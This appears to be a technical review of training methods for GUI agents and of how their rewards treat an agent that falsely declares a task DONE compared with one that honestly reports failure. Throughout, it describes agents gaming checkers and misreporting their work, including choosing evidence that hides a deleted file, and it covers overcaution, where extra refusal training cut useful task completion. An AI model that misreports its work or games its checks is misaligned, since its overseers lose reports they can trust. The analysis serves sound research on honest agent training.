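The benchmark results don't show the penalty's effect separately either. The smaller trained agent completed 30.0% of AndroidWorld tasks, 6.5 points more than a version with neither the penalty nor the speed bonus, so either could have caused the gain. Training also discarded groups in which every attempt failed, so the penalty could only affect tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

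### Treating some failures as better than others

An agent that makes three of four edits has learned something useful, even if its attempt fails. LACL-GUI, from Gu and colleagues, tries to preserve such progress by suppressing some failures less than others. It builds on REAL, which scores each attempt by the average change in the log-probability of its actions since the last update. Training then raises the scores of successes and lowers those of failures. LACL-GUI adds this term to a failure's score:

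ε(E − μ)

Software compares the failed attempt's screenshots with those of the shortest known success and finds the first step where they clearly differ. E is the number of steps from that point to the end, plus one.

An attempt that never departs from the successful one therefore has an E of 1. The other two symbols are μ, a weighted average of E over the failures in the group, and ε, which is 0.03. Training penalizes failures with higher scores more heavily, so it mostly suppresses attempts that went wrong early and then continued for many more steps.

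This is lenient towards an agent that stops just short of the goal. Say the shortest success takes 16 steps. One failed attempt matches its first 12 steps and then declares DONE, so its E is 1. Another goes wrong at step 5 and continues to step 40, so its E is 37. If their scores are otherwise equal, the longer attempt gets about 2.9 times as much weight, because e^(0.03 × 36) is about 2.9.

Because the score is an average over steps, training under REAL alone would push down each step of the 12-step failure about 3.3 times as hard as each step of the 40-step failure. LACL-GUI reduces that ratio to about 1.1. Training still discourages the final DONE, but without most of the extra pressure that REAL puts on short failures. An honest FAIL at step 12 would be treated exactly the same way.

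The larger LACL-GUI agent had a 50.0% success rate on 222 OSWorld tasks, compared with 47.3% for REAL and 47.2% for GRPO, a difference of about six tasks. Gu and colleagues trained and evaluated the agents on the same tasks and reported each method's best checkpoint, so the lead may be partly luck. The smaller agent led REAL by 1.5 percentage points.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADMIRE, a method that rewards failed attempts for partial progress. GPT-4o reads a successful attempt and writes an ordered list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". It revises the list when the agent finds a better route. If a failed attempt reaches k of K milestones, each of its steps gets a reward of k/K, and the steps that reached a milestone get a bonus. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reached a milestone get milestone rewards.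 The milestone rewards start with a weight of 0.3, which shrinks during training.

To check the milestones, which the researchers call verifiable, the software compares the text of each one with a text description of the agent's action and counts a match if the two are similar enough. It doesn't look at the screen, so "Click Save" could match even if the click missed the button. On 500 hand-labelled pairs, the matching was right 81.3% of the time and took about 11 seconds. GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time but took about 780 seconds.

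ADMIRE can also reward a false claim directly. Suppose eight attempts of equal length all fail, with four reaching three of the four milestones and four reaching only one. Ignoring bonuses, each step earns 0.75 in the first four attempts and 0.25 in the others, so the group-normalised advantages are +1 and −1. A false DONE at the end of a three-milestone attempt would then get the same +1 as the useful edits. With an outcome reward, every advantage in this group would be zero. Reducing the weight of the milestone rewards wouldn't help, because the normalisation cancels the change. In a group that also contains successes, the false DONE would usually get a negative advantage.

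With ADMIRE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 44.0% of AndroidWorld tasks. It reached 39.7% with an outcome reward and 36.2% when GPT-4o scored every step. On the hard tasks the difference looks large, at 19.0% against 9.5% for the outcome reward, but these percentages fit a set of 21 tasks, so they represent four successes and two. (The same model started at 32.8% here and at 22.0% in the MobileGUI-RL tests, so the two methods' final scores aren't comparable.)

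When Zheng and colleagues removed the k/K reward from failed attempts, performance dropped more than in any of their other variants. This term can reward a false DONE after partial work, but it also seems to be the part of the reward that helps the agent learn most.

### Asking the agent for proof

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) has the agent present evidence that it did the task. To end an attempt, the agent calls a "submit" tool with a message and the numbers of one to three earlier steps. The software retrieves the recorded action and resulting screen for each step, so the agent can't forge the evidence it chooses. The agent can also take extra steps to create evidence, such as opening a list to show that a new entry is there. Each screen is provided as a text description of its contents, not an image.

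A language model, DeepSeek-R1, then judges the message and the evidence three times, and the task passes if at least two verdicts are positive. The agent receives a reward of 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 for completing the task. It loses 1 for badly formatted output and a small amount for submitting too much evidence.

Evidence counts as relevant even if it proves that the agent failed. For instance, if the task was to turn off Wi-Fi, a snapshot with Wi-Fi still on earns 0.2. The agent gets this reward whether it reports the failure or claims success, so the reward doesn't favor honest reports.

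The instructions also discourage honesty. They tell the agent to "Never give up or state that a task is impossible", and the judge to fail any response that admits failure, without examining its evidence for success. An honest admission of failure can therefore earn at most 0.2, while a false claim of completion earns 0.28 on average if the judge wrongly accepts one in ten.

An agent could still choose favorable evidence, although the judge's rules limit this. The judge must assume that anything the evidence doesn't show didn't happen, so leaving out a required edit doesn't help. But an agent that made every edit and also deleted an unrelated file could omit the deletion step. It could also show a correct setting and leave out a later step that changed it back. A judge that reads the whole attempt might notice both problems.

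The researchers tested the method on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks:

| Model | Prompting only | Ordinary imitation | Imitation with evidence | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.1% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 19.6% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

Imitation with evidence beat ordinary imitation for all four models. Both used the same 726 training tasks, but the demonstrations with evidence came from different models, which may explain part of the gain. Every reinforcement learning run required evidence, so the last column can't show whether that requirement helped at that stage. Another language model scored the tests, so there is some risk that the agents had learned to look convincing.

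Training reduced the evidence submitted to about 1.5 pieces per attempt. Llama 3.1-8B at first submitted its last few screens and later only the final one. That may be enough when the final screen shows everything, but it doesn't look like the agent was carefully checking each requirement.

### Closing loopholes in the checker

If a checker doesn't test a requirement, the agent can learn to skip it and declare the task done. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps before training begins. Four language models build each task. One writes the instruction, the second prepares the files, the third writes the checker, and the fourth produces a correct result and several near misses containing plausible mistakes, such as a wrong value or a forgotten step.

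One task asks the agent to enter a formula in cell D5 of a timesheet and display the result to two decimal places. Each of its two near misses meets only one of these requirements. A checker that tested only for the formula would give full marks to the near miss that lacks the formatting, and an agent trained with it would get no extra reward for formatting the cell.

The software runs the checker on all these files. The untouched file must score 0, the correct one must score 1, and every near miss must score less than 1. If the checker fails this test, the third model rewrites it and the software tests it against new examples. A task whose checker still fails after two repairs is dropped. For the timesheet, the software also changed two unrelated cells in the correct file and confirmed that it still scored 1, to guard against a checker that rejects good work.

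The test has two weaknesses. It covers only the examples of mistakes that a language model generated, and an agent may find others during training. It also allows generous partial credit. Both near misses in the timesheet task score 0.5, so an agent that did half the work and declared it finished would earn half the reward, and would get a positive advantage if its group averaged 0.3.

Qwen3.5-9B completed 41.8% of OSWorld tasks before the researchers trained it, 49.7% after imitation learning, and 54.2% after reinforcement learning on tasks with tested checkers. They didn't train a comparison agent with untested checkers, so it is unknown how much the near misses contributed. Still, the test finds checker errors that would otherwise reward false claims, and it takes few resources compared with training.

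### Filtering the examples

Fara-1.5, a family of web agents from Microsoft, learns only by imitation. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, had GPT-5.4 attempt many tasks on live websites and on six imitation sites, and kept an attempt only if it passed three checks:

- **Correctness.** On live websites, the Universal Verifier's process score had to be at least 0.8. On the imitation sites, a model compared the database before and after the attempt, or compared the agent's answer with a stored one.
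- **Efficiency.** A model judge had to rate the attempt at least 4 out of 5.
- **Asking the user.** The agent had to stop and ask when it lacked personal details or permission for an irreversible action.

The first check is meant to catch invented results, and the third catches invented information about the user. For example, if someone asks to join a mailing list without giving an email address, an attempt in which the agent makes one up doesn't enter the training set.

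The process score could also admit attempts in which the agent honestly reports failure, since it doesn't penalise an agent for reporting a login wall. These examples would be valuable because most imitation learning datasets contain only successes. However, it can also admit attempts in which the agent did most of the work but ended in the wrong state.

The test results suggest how often this might happen. On WebTailBench v1.5, which uses the same 0.8 threshold, the GPT-5.4 agent passed on process in 79.6% of attempts but on outcome in only 57.4%, so at least 28% of the attempts that passed on process failed on outcome. Some of these may have been honest reports of obstacles and others false claims. The imitation sites avoid most of this problem because the database shows what changed.

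Awadallah and colleagues list repeated checks of the page's state among the habits they want the efficiency check to remove. Removing them makes the agent faster, but the agent could then also skip a second check that would reveal an unsaved form.

Fara1.5-9B succeeded on 63.4% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 34.1% for the older Fara-7B. The newer model also had a better starting model, a stronger teacher and new training sites, so the gain can't be attributed to the filters alone.

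### One task, three of four edits done

Suppose an agent has 24 steps to make four edits to a document, and after 12 steps it has made three. The table shows the reward each method gives if its judge makes no mistakes and each edit counts equally as a milestone or as a point in the score. It leaves out the small bonuses and penalties, and it assumes that the *SmartSnap* agent submits relevant evidence when it stops.

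| Method | DONE now | Honest partial report now | Continue and finish | Continue but run out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-failure penalty, Shi and colleagues | −0.5β | −0.5β | Success reward, reduced for length | 0 |
| Ranked failures, Gu and colleagues | Mild suppression (E = 1) | Mild suppression (E = 1) | Reinforcement | Stronger suppression (E up to 13) |
| Milestones, Zheng and colleagues | 0.225 per step | 0.225 per step | Success reward and milestone rewards | 0.225 per step |
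| Evidence, *SmartSnap* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | No reward for evidence |
| Tested checkers, Kang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Filtered examples, Awadallah and colleagues | Rejected | Rejected | Kept if efficient | Rejected |

All six methods in the table favour finishing the fourth edit, so they can reduce false claims by making the agent more capable or more persistent. But they all treat the false DONE and the honest report the same way, so an agent that can't make the last edit has no incentive to say so.

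Partial credit can make stopping early the better choice. An agent that already has a score of 0.75 gains 0.25 if it completes the last edit but loses 0.75 if it ruins the file. Stopping has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of ruining the file is more than a third of the chance of finishing. If the reward were 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, the agent would lose no reward by trying the last edit.

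Developers could make the two columns differ by adding the penalty for false claims discussed earlier. *SmartSnap* would need only a small change, because its judge already receives both the message and the evidence. It could give the 0.2 reward only when the evidence supports the message, so the honest partial report would receive 0.2 and the false DONE would receive nothing.

### Agents that become reluctant to finish

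Punishing false claims too harshly could produce agents that refuse tasks or never stop checking. The clearest warning comes from Kang and colleagues, who added refusals to the imitation data to make their agent safer. The agent completed 48.5% of OSWorld tasks with a modest number of refusals, but 43.2% when they replaced other safety examples with more refusals. Its resistance to attacks hardly changed.

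These refusals concerned harmful tasks and tasks with no safe way to finish, not uncertainty about whether the work was done. The lower score doesn't show whether the agent refused ordinary tasks or became worse at them, but it does suggest that too many examples of stopping can reduce useful work.

Fara-7B's developers trained it never to take an irreversible step, such as submitting a form or paying, so it left many tasks for the user to finish. Fara-1.5 can take these steps once the user approves. Its tests can't show whether it asks too often, because the test software answers every question with the same instruction to continue without inventing anything or taking an irreversible step. WebTailBench v1.5 also counts a proper stop before such a step as a success.

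Agents show little sign of prolonging their attempts. The *SmartSnap* agents took fewer turns as training went on, even though they could take extra steps to gather evidence. LACL-GUI's agent also used fewer steps, on both successful and failed tasks. MobileGUI-RL is the method most likely to encourage pointless waiting. Counting how many of its agent's failed attempts end in the last few steps before the limit would test this.
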